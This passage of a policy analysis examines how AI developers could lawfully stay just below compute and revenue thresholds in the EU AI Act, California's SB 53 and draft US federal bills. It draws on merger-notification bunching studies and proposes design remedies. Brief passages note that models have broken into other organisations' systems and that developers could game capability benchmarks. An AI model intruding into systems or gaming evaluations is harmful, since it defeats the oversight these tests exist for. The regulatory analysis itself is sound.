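The exclusion may do little harm. A developer that publishes a frontier model gives up much of the income from selling access to it, which is a lot to give up to avoid a review that it can decline anyway. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones, so an open model would seldom have been the first with a new dangerous ability. It is also unclear when the exclusion begins to apply. A model intended for open release is still closed until it is published,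 and the developer could change its mind, so the government might reasonably ask to see it before release.

The AI Act lets providers of free, open-source models skip part of the technical documentation, but only if the model carries no systemic risk. The provider of an open model at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has all the duties of a closed model's provider. At 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP, an open model's provider would avoid the presumption of systemic risk and some of the ordinary paperwork, so the developer of an open model has slightly more to gain from staying below the threshold than the developer of a closed one.

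In California, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the developer has to produce a transparency report. New York and Illinois also make no general exception for open models.

The method used to make a model safer matters most when the model is released openly. Classifiers and customer checks work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer plans to publish the weights, filtering the training data is the main protection that can still work after release, though users can still give the model the missing information.

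### Previews for selected users

In a staged release, a few users get the model before everyone else, as happened with Mythos Preview and with Astra's full cyber abilities.

Under SB 53, whether a preview counts as deployment may depend on what its users do with it. A developer that gives a university laboratory access to its model to look for faults does not yet owe a transparency report, because access for evaluation is exempt. A bank that uses the same preview to secure its own software is putting it to practical use, which looks much more like deployment. Developers tend to call both groups testers. A company could postpone its report for months by applying that label to users like the bank, and the state would have to find out what they were actually doing with the model.

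The AI Act sets no minimum number of customers, so a developer that supplies a model to even one European company for commercial use has probably placed it on the market, even if it charges nothing. A preview limited to American organisations would not place the model on the European market. Developers may therefore delay a model's European release, which is lawful, partly to finish their paperwork first.

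Under the federal framework, a preview for trusted partners comes after the government's review, so a developer cannot use the preview to avoid review. A developer that gives the model to customers of its own choosing before the review has declined to follow the voluntary process.

### Revenue and affiliates

Only the state laws depend on the size of the company. A small European subsidiary does not help a company avoid the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, because their trigger depends on the model. Anthropic, for example, names its Irish company as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area, but they are the same models it sells elsewhere.

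California's revenue test uses the previous calendar year's figures and includes affiliates. Suppose a group with $3 billion in sales sets up a subsidiary that earns $40 million and trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The subsidiary is still a large frontier developer. To argue that the two are no longer affiliates, the group would have to give up control of the subsidiary, for instance by selling most of its shares to an unrelated buyer. Few companies would be willing to lose their best model to avoid publishing a safety framework.

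Using the previous year's revenue gives a fast-growing company some time before it counts as a large developer. If it earns $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it does not become a large developer until 2028, even if it releases its most capable model in 2027. During 2027 it has only the duties that apply to every frontier developer, so it does not have to publish a safety framework or send summaries of internal risk to the state.

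Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing can train a model as large as any competitor's and remain a small developer under all three state laws.

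## When staying below a threshold pays, and whether developers have done it

A developer can lawfully stay below a threshold in several ways, nearly all of which have drawbacks. Whether it uses them depends on how those drawbacks compare with the drawbacks of being above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows how large either is for a frontier model. A simple model of this choice still helps identify the developers with the most to gain, and it can be checked against thousands of merger control cases.

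### A simple model of the choice

As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose that what an AI model earns grows with the logarithm of compute, so every doubling of compute adds the same amount. Each unit of compute has the same price. A company that crosses the threshold also incurs a fixed cost K, the total cost of the resulting duties, including staff, outside tests, delay and lost sales.

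If there were no threshold, the company would keep adding compute until a little more would earn only what it cost. Call the compute bill for this preferred run v, and suppose the run is r times the threshold. At that size, 1 percent more compute earns 1 percent of v, which fixes the scale of the return. A company that stops at the threshold instead gives up v ln r in returns and saves v(1 − 1/r) on compute. Stopping pays when

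K > v(ln r − 1 + 1/r).

| Preferred run, as a multiple of the threshold | Return given up | Compute saved | Net cost of stopping at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.9% of v | 4.8% of v | 0.1% of v |
| 1.2 | 18.2% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 230% | 90% | 140% |

A company loses little by making small cuts to its planned compute, because the last units were barely worth their price. For small cuts, the net loss grows roughly with the square of the amount by which the plan exceeds the threshold, so a company 10 percent over loses about four times as much by cutting back to the threshold as a company 5 percent over.

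If compute for the invented company's planned run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations costs $50 million, the company loses about $60,000 by stopping at the EU threshold, which is less than the cost of almost any set of legal duties. A company that wanted ten times the threshold compute would lose far more than the cost of its run, because it would give up most of what made the project worthwhile.

Avoidance is therefore most likely among companies that want runs just above the threshold, and a larger K extends it to larger runs. If K is $1 million of paperwork on a $50 million run, stopping at the threshold pays for companies that wanted runs up to about 1.23 times the threshold. Suppose the duties also delay the launch by a month, and the model would have earned $1 million a day. If those sales are lost for good, K is at least $30 million, and stopping pays up to about 3.8 times the threshold. The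 loss is smaller if customers buy a month later, but they may instead buy from a competitor and stay there. So a regulator that wants to discourage avoidance might do better to respond faster than to reduce paperwork.

The same paperwork gives developers less reason to stay below the threshold on bigger runs. For a $500 million run, avoiding $1 million of paperwork makes it worthwhile to stop below the threshold only if the run would otherwise exceed it by no more than about 7%.

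The model leaves out several things that could change these numbers a good deal. A company incurs much of K only once. A developer that already has a systemic-risk model has written its safety framework and hired the staff, so its next model costs less to bring into compliance. The developer with most to gain from a cut is therefore probably one approaching the threshold for the first time. In the EU, staying below the threshold also doesn't guarantee the saving, because the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. If a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance of that, its expected saving is only three-quarters of K.

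Competition makes staying below a threshold less attractive. A company that sells the best model on the market may lose much of its business by coming second, so its return on training computation is steeper than a logarithm. The logarithmic model also assumes that the company can stay below the threshold only by shrinking its training run. A company that can get the same abilities through distillation, or by using more computation for each answer, may lose nothing.

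If companies behave roughly this way, a chart of all models by training compute should have a cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, and a gap just above it.

### What happened when the merger threshold rose

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice and wait up to 30 days before closing it. Smaller mergers are just as illegal if they harm competition, but companies don't have to report them in advance. Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, puts the current threshold at $134 million, and much higher for some deals.

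Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied how companies responded when Congress raised the threshold for merger notification. In February 2001 the main threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. Deals between those values became exempt, while deals above $50 million required notification both before and after the change. He compared the two groups from 1994 to 2011. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with all other mergers, because mergers between competitors are most at risk from review.

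The agencies almost stopped investigating the newly exempt deals. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) reports an average of 1,732 notifications of such deals a year before the change and 5 a year after it. Investigations fell from 160 to 12 a year, although companies were still making about 1,600 of these deals annually. The chance of an investigation dropped from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 133. Investigations of the larger deals fell only from 286 to 250 a year.

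Wollmann estimates that the higher threshold led to 324 more mergers between competitors each year than there would otherwise have been. This rise is relative to the comparison groups. The total number of newly exempt mergers fell after 2001, as merger activity did generally, but mergers between competitors held up much better than the rest.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts the method but objects that the name "stealth consolidation" sounds sinister. The data can't show that the additional mergers raised prices, and the industry codes Wollmann used to identify competitors are often far broader than a real market. Companies may also have had innocent reasons, such as lower regulatory costs or fear that the agencies would wrongly challenge a harmless deal.

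Paperwork alone is not a very good explanation, since companies that don't compete with each other saved it too, and their mergers did not rise in the same way. The filing fee came to well under 1 percent of a $50 million deal. But Stapp's point about wrongful challenges is harder to answer, because competitors have more reason to fear one even when their merger is harmless. The study is good evidence that companies respond to scrutiny, and little evidence of how much damage the unscrutinised deals did. (Even before 2001, the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year. Wollmann notes that companies usually restructure a challenged merger rather than abandon it, so what an exempt company escapes is often a negotiated redesign.)

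Companies in this study could do more deals of a size that was now exempt, without lowering any deal's price to get below the threshold. A threshold for AI could similarly lead developers to plan more mid-sized models, without any of them falling just below it at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Deals that stop just short of the line

People like round numbers, so Wollmann did not look for bunching at $50 million. His data contain 293 deals at exactly that price, but only 5 to 10 in each nearby $100,000 interval. He also thought companies were unlikely to trim a deal, since the law forbids them to arrange one in order to avoid notification. But in 1987 the British construction company Beazer, which was planning to take over the American firm Koppers, kept its purchase of Koppers shares to $14.8 million, below the $15 million threshold, according to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR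 a transaction for avoidance* (2026).

Since 2005 the threshold has changed every year with national income, so it seldom falls on a round number. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, used this to test for bunching in 19,886 American deals from 2001 to early 2020. They sorted the deals into $2.5 million bands by distance from that year's threshold, and estimated the expected number in each band by averaging the two bands beside it.

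| Band | Expected deals | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the line | 121 | 176 |
| Just above the line | 141 | 96 |

The 55 extra deals below the threshold and the 45 missing deals above it match the pattern that the simple model predicts. The pattern did not appear for hotels and real estate, which are always exempt, or when the researchers used the following year's threshold. They also tried 50 false thresholds, and only one produced a stronger break than the real one.

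Kepler and his co-authors examined contracts to see how companies kept the deal value down. Buyers paid less over the target's estimated worth and compensated with other terms. They more often used earn-outs, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs and leave room for judgement about what a deal is worth today. They also accepted more of the risk of hidden problems and were more likely to keep the target's chief executive in a job. This redesign changed only the value that the agencies count, and the same companies still merged.

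The evidence of harm is more mixed. Deals between competitors bunched more strongly just below the line, and average profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more after these deals than after similar deals just above it. The direct evidence on shop prices comes from only three acquisitions, one of them just below the line, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

Bunching was also rare, with 55 extra deals over 19 years, or about three a year. The researchers say these deals would have increased the number of in-depth investigations by the agencies by up to 6 percent, but that figure seems to assume that all 55 would have been investigated. They also mention that Wollmann found no bunching among kidney-dialysis companies and put this down to the legal risk of deliberate avoidance.

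All such counts miss many mergers. In Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), 59.7 percent of American deals have no published value, and that share grew after the threshold rose. He thinks some companies withhold the price so that the agencies won't notice the deal. If he is right, the counts leave out the companies most eager to avoid scrutiny.

### Which companies go under the line

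In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects to find out whether established companies buy young competitors to shut their projects down. They called a purchase overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way.

Many drug start-ups have so few assets that their sale needs no notification unless its value exceeds a second, higher threshold, which was set at $200 million in 2000 and has changed since. Within 5 percent of that threshold, purchases in which the buyer's and start-up's drug projects overlapped bunched just below it, while other purchases showed no such bunching.

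Projects bought just below the line also fared worse. The new owners discontinued 94.6 percent of them and brought 1.8 percent to market, against 83.3 percent and 9.1 percent just above it. A slightly cheaper project might be slightly less promising, so the researchers repeated the comparison around a false line based on $150 million, where they found no such difference. (The launch rates may rest on very few drugs. One launch in 56 projects below the line and six in 66 above it would give the same percentages.)

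"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions it studied were meant to stop the development of a competing drug. The prospect of a sale may also encourage people to start drug companies, so the paper doesn't conclude that society is worse off overall.

The study's most important finding for AI is that the purchases just below the line weren't a random selection. A company that expects a review to go badly has a larger K, so it will go further to avoid one. If the same is true of AI, the models just below a threshold could be more worrying than those just above it, even though they used less compute.

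How far the merger pattern applies to AI regulation depends on the consequences of a review. The merger agencies can stop a deal or force changes to it. California's duties cost careful and careless developers about the same, at least on paper, and no official can refuse permission to release a model. The EU's duties to assess and reduce risk probably cost more for a dangerous model, and the Commission can order measures, so the pattern is more likely to appear there.

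### Too few AI models to show bunching

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's counts, which showed that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had used more than 10^26. By June, Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP had reached 33.

That is too few for the kind of test that works on mergers. If the 28 or so models between the two lines were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about two would fall within 20 percent above 10^25. If every developer in that band had kept their models below the line instead, only about two models would have moved from one side to the other. A band that averages two models would be empty by chance about one time in seven.

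Time may solve this problem. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models at the end of 2028.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To get these figures, they projected the total computing available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. If they are right, there will be around 84 models between the two thresholds. Assuming the same even spread, about seven of these would fall just above 10^25, so chance alone would be unlikely to leave that band empty.

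Epoch AI's June 2025 count fits the starting point of the forecast, but two months of growth can't test a prediction for 2028. Kumar and Manning also note that their forecast may be too high, because legal duties could discourage developers from releasing models above the threshold. They did not estimate the size of this effect. If the count for 2028 is only 80, avoidance will be one of several possible explanations. Developers may have found cheaper ways to train, investors may have lost enthusiasm, or companies may have moved more of their computing from training to answering users.

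Data on more models will help show whether developers stay below thresholds only if outsiders can measure each model's training compute well, and at present they mostly can't. Merging companies sometimes publish the price of the deal, but for many commercial models, outsiders have to estimate the compute from hints about hardware, training time and performance. The database that Kumar and Manning used lists GPT-4o, the largest model of 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI did not publish the number of parameters or tokens behind that figure.

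Even the 30 percent error that the Commission accepts in companies' own compute estimates is enough to hide bunching. A model that used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. A cluster of models just under the threshold would therefore appear spread out on both sides of it.

The database also covers only notable models, such as those that are widely cited, expensive, popular or among the best at something. If a developer deliberately built a slightly smaller model and did not advertise it, the model might never be included. The AI Office is better placed than any outsider to spot such models. Providers must notify it only about models above the threshold, but providers of ordinary general-purpose models must also document their training compute, and the office can ask to see the documents.

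### What developers say about thresholds

Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that compute thresholds could give developers a reason to game the number instead of addressing the risks. It also complained that there was no settled way to count FLOP, and asked for clearer methods and thresholds that change over time.

Cohere had an interest in keeping such rules light, and it was predicting what developers might do rather than describing anything it had done. Basic facts were also hard to establish at the time. Cohere wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, whereas Kumar and Manning put Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold.

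A commentary from about the same period, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, explains why it is hard to infer motives from compute figures. American law also regulates banks more strictly once they pass a certain size, but banks generally want to grow, so one that stays small to avoid the rules is acting against its other interests. An AI developer already wants to spend less on compute, and a threshold only gives it one more reason to do so.

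A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may only reflect a more efficient method or a tight budget. Hyperdimensional adds that American export controls leave most Chinese companies short of chips. Staying just under a compute threshold therefore looks less suspicious than a bank's decision to stop growing just under a legal limit, because training a good model with little compute is also a sign of competence. A competent developer may still be trying to avoid the threshold.

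### Why GPT-5 is not good evidence

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could look like a case of avoidance. Each new generation had usually taken much more training compute than the last, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, the company's previous large model.

The use of a smaller model has a technical explanation. Developers had recently learned to improve models a great deal, especially at reasoning, through reinforcement learning after the main training run. For a while, OpenAI could gain more by spending compute on that stage with a smaller model than by training a larger one. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users.

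The dates and numbers also fit poorly with avoidance. GPT-5 was very probably still well above 10^25 FLOP, so the reduction would not have taken it out of the EU's stricter class. California's 10^26 threshold did not take effect until January 2026. OpenAI could have anticipated that law, but the technical reasons were enough to explain the reduction. The drop does show that a decision unrelated to regulation can easily produce the same figures as avoidance.

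### Whether there is a confirmed case

None of this evidence confirms that an AI developer has kept a model below a threshold to avoid the duties above it. The model counts are too small and rough to reveal bunching, the developers' statements are only warnings, and the GPT-5 case has a better explanation than avoidance.

That offers little reassurance, because the European duties have applied only since August 2025 and California's only since January 2026, so few developers have planned a training run from the start with both in force. Avoidance is also lawful and leaves little evidence. A company that decides to train on 8 trillion tokens instead of 9 trillion has no reason to announce why. The simple model suggests that some companies near the threshold would find such a cut worthwhile, and the merger record suggests that a small number of them would make it, but neither can show whether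 any AI company has done so.

To confirm that a developer deliberately stayed below a threshold, an investigator would need evidence of what it would have done without the threshold. An internal plan for a larger training run would help, particularly if it noted the legal consequences of finishing the run. Testimony from an employee who was present when the decision was made would also help. Several models from one company just below the same threshold would suggest avoidance, though the company might have chosen that size for ordinary reasons.

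In Europe, the clearest sign that a developer had deliberately stayed below a threshold would be a notification followed by a smaller training run. The AI Office would still have to ask why the plan changed, and because notifications are confidential, outsiders would probably not learn of the change.

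## Designing thresholds that are hard to avoid

A company that plans a training run 5 percent over a compute threshold can easily cut it back, and outsiders would struggle to show why it did so. Lawmakers can make such cuts less rewarding by adding other triggers, letting officials apply the rules to models below the threshold, or basing duties on something other than compute. The best option depends partly on whether compute is a good trigger.

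### Whether compute should be the trigger

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks compute thresholds work badly whether or not regulators raise them over time. If the threshold rises with the largest models, it covers only a few rich companies that already test their models, while smaller developers soon build equally capable models with less compute. If it stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry as computing gets cheaper. Ball would keep some reporting at the highest levels of compute, but otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and shared testing practices. Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor stand-in for risk and that fixed thresholds quickly become obsolete.

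Part of Ball's argument is now out of date. He weighed the burden of regulation against a "lack of manifest harms", but models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since broken into other organisations' systems. His dilemma about where to set the threshold remains.

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They concede that compute is a crude measure. It correlates with a model's error, error correlates with ability, and ability correlates with risk, but each link is loose. (If each correlation were 0.9 and nothing else connected the four, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.73.) They value compute because it is available early and because cloud companies can verify it without seeing the model. They would use it only to select models for closer review, and would use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

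Heim and Koessler also call compute hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. This is right for a company that planned to use twice the threshold, but much less convincing for one that planned to exceed it by 5 percent, since the loss in capability may be too small to measure. It is also less convincing for a company that changes its methods by distilling a stronger model. But their advice to attach only light duties to compute would discourage avoidance, because a company would gain less by staying below the threshold.

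Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds a practical objection to relying on capability tests alone. Every new model would need expensive tests that start-ups could not afford, and nearly all of those models would be harmless. Some filter for choosing which models to test therefore seems necessary, though it could be based on the size of the company instead of the size of the training run.

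Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have since argued for that option. Their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment proposed placing duties on companies that spend very large sums on AI research. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company conducts all its work, including its work on models it never releases, and that the compute used for any one model is a poor guide to this.

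### How the pending federal bills define coverage

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covered only developers that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had earned more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this revenue floor among the ways the draft differs from the state laws.

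A company funded entirely by investors would have had no obligations under the draft, however large its model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion at the author's last count.

On 23 July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its basic duties, transparency and incident reports, have no revenue floor. But a developer must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit only if its revenue exceeds $50 million and it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A company that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still escape these heavier duties, so the bill only narrows the loophole. The top tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, adds continuing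 assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

Although these tiers depend on the company, the safety framework has to cover only "each frontier model", meaning any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developer could train a dangerous model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and leave it out of the framework. The bill's emergency power has the same limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but this power would not cover a model below the threshold.

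The definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by another in that way, or shares an owner with another in that way. Read literally, this omits a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well read the bill to include such subsidiaries, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

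Another member, Ted Lieu, proposes to let the Homeland Security Department order the most powerful systems shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the company selling access to it took in at least $500 million from it the year before. A new system has no prior-year revenue, so the bill would apparently not cover it at launch.

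Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it, which covers a company that meets either of two tests.

| Proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company | Ways to stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million | Fail either test |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Above 10^26 operations | None | Use less compute |
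| FRONTIER Act, framework and audit | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Fail any one of the three |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training compute worth over $100 million | At least $500 million from the system in the prior year | Fail either test |
| Anthropic's framework | A "very large" model | AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Train a smaller model, or stay below both company lines |

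Congress has passed none of these, and the FRONTIER Act is changing. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes changes concerning state law, incident reporting and AI systems that help build new models, but does not mention the thresholds.

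Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, discussed in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer has far more to gain from staying outside such a law than from avoiding a transparency report. In the merger record, the companies that expected trouble from a review were the most likely to stay just below the review threshold, so a licensing law needs especially careful definitions.

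### More triggers, and a power to designate

A developer can avoid a law with one trigger by changing one thing, but if the law joins several triggers with "or", the developer has to stay below all of them. Transformer notes that versions of California's SB 1047 would have covered a model that exceeded a certain amount of compute or a certain cost, or that had abilities similar to those of models at the compute threshold. A cheap distilled model that performed like a frontier model would have met the ability test.

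Every extra trigger brings in some harmless models and gives developers something else to measure. The ability test is also vague, and Transformer itself calls it "a bit of a fudge". A developer could honestly conclude that its model was not similar enough, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving otherwise.

If officials can designate a model for review even when it falls below the threshold, they can counter any method of staying below it, including methods nobody foresaw when drafting the law. Designation also has an advantage over lowering the threshold, because officials can make it very likely for a dangerous model and very unlikely for a harmless one of the same size. The developers of the most dangerous models therefore gain the least from reducing a model's size to avoid review.

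A power to designate models leaves developers with less certainty about which rules apply to them. It also depends on officials knowing that a model exists and what it can do, and being willing to act. The European Commission has not publicly designated any model. Officials can still use the power as leverage in private negotiations, which is a reason to require a written record whenever they decide against designating a model.

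### Counting linked work together

A cumulative count prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one project into several runs, and including affiliates in the count prevents it from doing so by moving the project to a subsidiary. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Remeasuring after every adjustment would be inconvenient for everyone involved.

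They also report that improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A developer near the threshold would naturally put its effort into this stage, because it is so productive and doesn't count toward the threshold. Since they wrote, developers have also moved much more of their compute into reinforcement learning. A better compromise would be to ignore any later change that used less than 1 percent of the original run's compute, until such changes together exceeded, say, 5 percent. Even then, counting all the compute fails when unconnected companies improve an open model one after another, because none of them controls the total.

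### Steps, schedules and early notice

If duties rise in steps, a developer saves less by staying below any one threshold. In the simple model of a developer's choice, $1 million in duties makes it worthwhile to shrink a $50 million training run to get below a threshold if the run would otherwise have been up to 1.23 times that threshold. If the law divided those duties into four equal steps at well-separated levels, each step would cost $250,000, and shrinking a run would be worthwhile only up to about 1.11 times each level. More companies would be near some level, but each would make a smaller cut and avoid only a quarter of the duties. If companies were equally common near every level, developers would avoid roughly half as much in total. Steps make the law more complicated, though, and they help less if one step accounts for most of the cost.

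Scheduled updates deal with thresholds that technology has made outdated. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should fall as developers need less compute for the same ability, and rise if the models it covers prove harmless or if it starts to burden small firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them.

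If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every nine months, an ability that took 10^26 operations at one review would take about 1.6 × 10^25 at the next. Under the bill, the official must consider these efficiency gains and set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk. The official could therefore have good reason to lower the threshold but would only have the power to raise it. The Canary Institute commentary recommends that Congress reverse this. An earlier bill was even more rigid, requiring a joint resolution of Congress for a new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

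As computing gets cheaper, it takes more of it to reach a fixed dollar threshold, even if no one decides to change the rule. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming rather optimistic rental prices, and that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On those figures, the $100 million in Lieu's bill would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations then and would buy twice that now, so larger models would fall below the threshold whether or not they are safe.

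Early notice helps most if it begins well below the main threshold. Suppose developers had to file a short form for any planned run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that filed a plan for 1.05 × 10^25 and finished at 9.96 × 10^24 would leave a record of the change, and officials could ask about it. Few companies would shrink a run to avoid the form. If the form cost $20,000 to prepare and the run cost $25 million, cutting back would save money only for a company whose planned run was within about 4 percent of the notice line.

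Officials could check the forms against cloud companies' records, but no outside company holds such records for a developer that uses its own data centres. Training plans are also commercially sensitive, so a leak would be damaging. And if a developer settles on the smaller run before it files anything, the form won't show that it had considered a larger one.

### Testing ability under fixed conditions

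A capability trigger is easier to avoid when the developer chooses how to run the test. The regulator should therefore fix the conditions: a version of the model that does not refuse, the tools it may use, the effort setting, the time limit and the amount of retraining allowed. In the experiments on removing biology knowledge, the amount of retraining alone could determine whether a model seemed to lack that knowledge, so if the rule doesn't specify an amount, the same model could fall on either side of the threshold. Fixed conditions also protect developers from officials who would test an unpopular company harder than its competitors.

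The regulator will have to revise the conditions as users find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might lower its score on a particular benchmark without changing much else about the model, which is a reason to keep the test questions secret and replace them often. Because good tests are expensive, a regulator would probably run them only on models that a cheaper filter, such as the notice line, had already picked out.

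### Covering the company instead of the model

If a law covers every model that a large developer trains, the developer can't avoid the law by shrinking, splitting or distilling a particular model. To do that, it would have to shrink the company, which few owners want to do.

Such a law would also cover many harmless models, such as translation tools and spam filters. Lawmakers could exempt models below some modest size, but developers could then design models to stay under that new threshold. Lawmakers would also have to define which spending counts. An investor whose share is too small to make it an affiliate might pay for the computing directly, keeping the developer's own spending below the spending threshold.

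The more serious gap is the small company with a very capable model, and DeepSeek is the usual example. Representative Pramila Jayapal tries to close this gap with a charter proposal that would license every AI company. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need it from a new authority. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out, the proposal does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear who would need a charter.

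### What an anti-avoidance rule can reach

American merger law has a general rule against avoidance, 16 CFR 801.90. If companies use a transaction or other device to avoid notification, the agencies disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In one of the rule's examples, the owner of twenty hardware stores sells them all to one buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, completed on successive days so that no contract reaches the threshold. The agencies treat the five contracts as one sale.

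In 2016 Toshiba wanted to sell its medical-imaging business to Canon but needed the money before merger reviews could finish. It sold the voting shares to a newly created company for about $900, and sold Canon an option on those shares, with other rights, for $6.1 billion. US authorities alleged that the new company was set up to avoid the notification rules, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each to settle.

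A similar rule for AI would work well against artificial splits. Suppose a developer trains a model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and passes it to a shell company, which adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the one-third limit in the EU guidelines, and hands it back. A regulator could treat this as one run of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule could also apply to a developer that published its synthetic data the day before using them, purely to keep the compute used to generate them out of the count.

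That rule would not cover a company that trains on 8 trillion tokens instead of 9 trillion. The five contracts were in substance one sale, but this company really did train a slightly smaller model, using 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. To cover it, lawmakers would need a stronger rule that imposed the duties on any developer that cut its run in order to escape them.

Somebody would then have to prove why the company made the cut. Say its training run would have cost $50 million. Dropping a trillion tokens saves about $5.5 million in computing and $1 million in compliance, removes the worst text and brings the launch forward by a few days. If the law applies only when avoidance was the sole purpose, the company always wins, because the cut had other benefits. If the test is whether the company would have made the cut without the threshold, even an honest manager may not know. The last tokens earn about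 what they cost, so any small consideration can change the decision.

Some technical records would help show whether a developer had planned a larger training run. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as training proceeds, on a schedule set for the planned length of the run. If a developer shortened the run partway through, the schedule may show it. Chip reservations, budgets and forecasts of the model's performance may also point to a larger plan. A company that chose the smaller run at the start would have no such evidence in its records.

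It might be more practical to ask developers that report compute just below the threshold to sign a short declaration stating the largest run they had planned and whether the threshold affected their decision. The EU accepts compute estimates within 30 percent, so the request could cover any developer that reports more than about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because its actual compute could be above the threshold. Avoidance would remain lawful, but a false declaration would not, and an investigator can prove a statement false more easily than prove a motive. However, lawyers would no doubt learn to draft declarations that disclosed very little.

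### Public, secret and partly secret thresholds

A developer can aim just below a public threshold, but it can do the same with a secret one only if the regulator will tell it whether a particular model is covered, as the American framework allows. Suppose the secret threshold is a score on a test marked from 0 to 100, and the developer can make versions of its model that score higher or lower. It could ask about a version that scores 50, then one that scores 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After seven answers, it would know the threshold to within one point. Officials can prevent this by limiting the number of questions, or by answering only about a model the developer commits to releasing.

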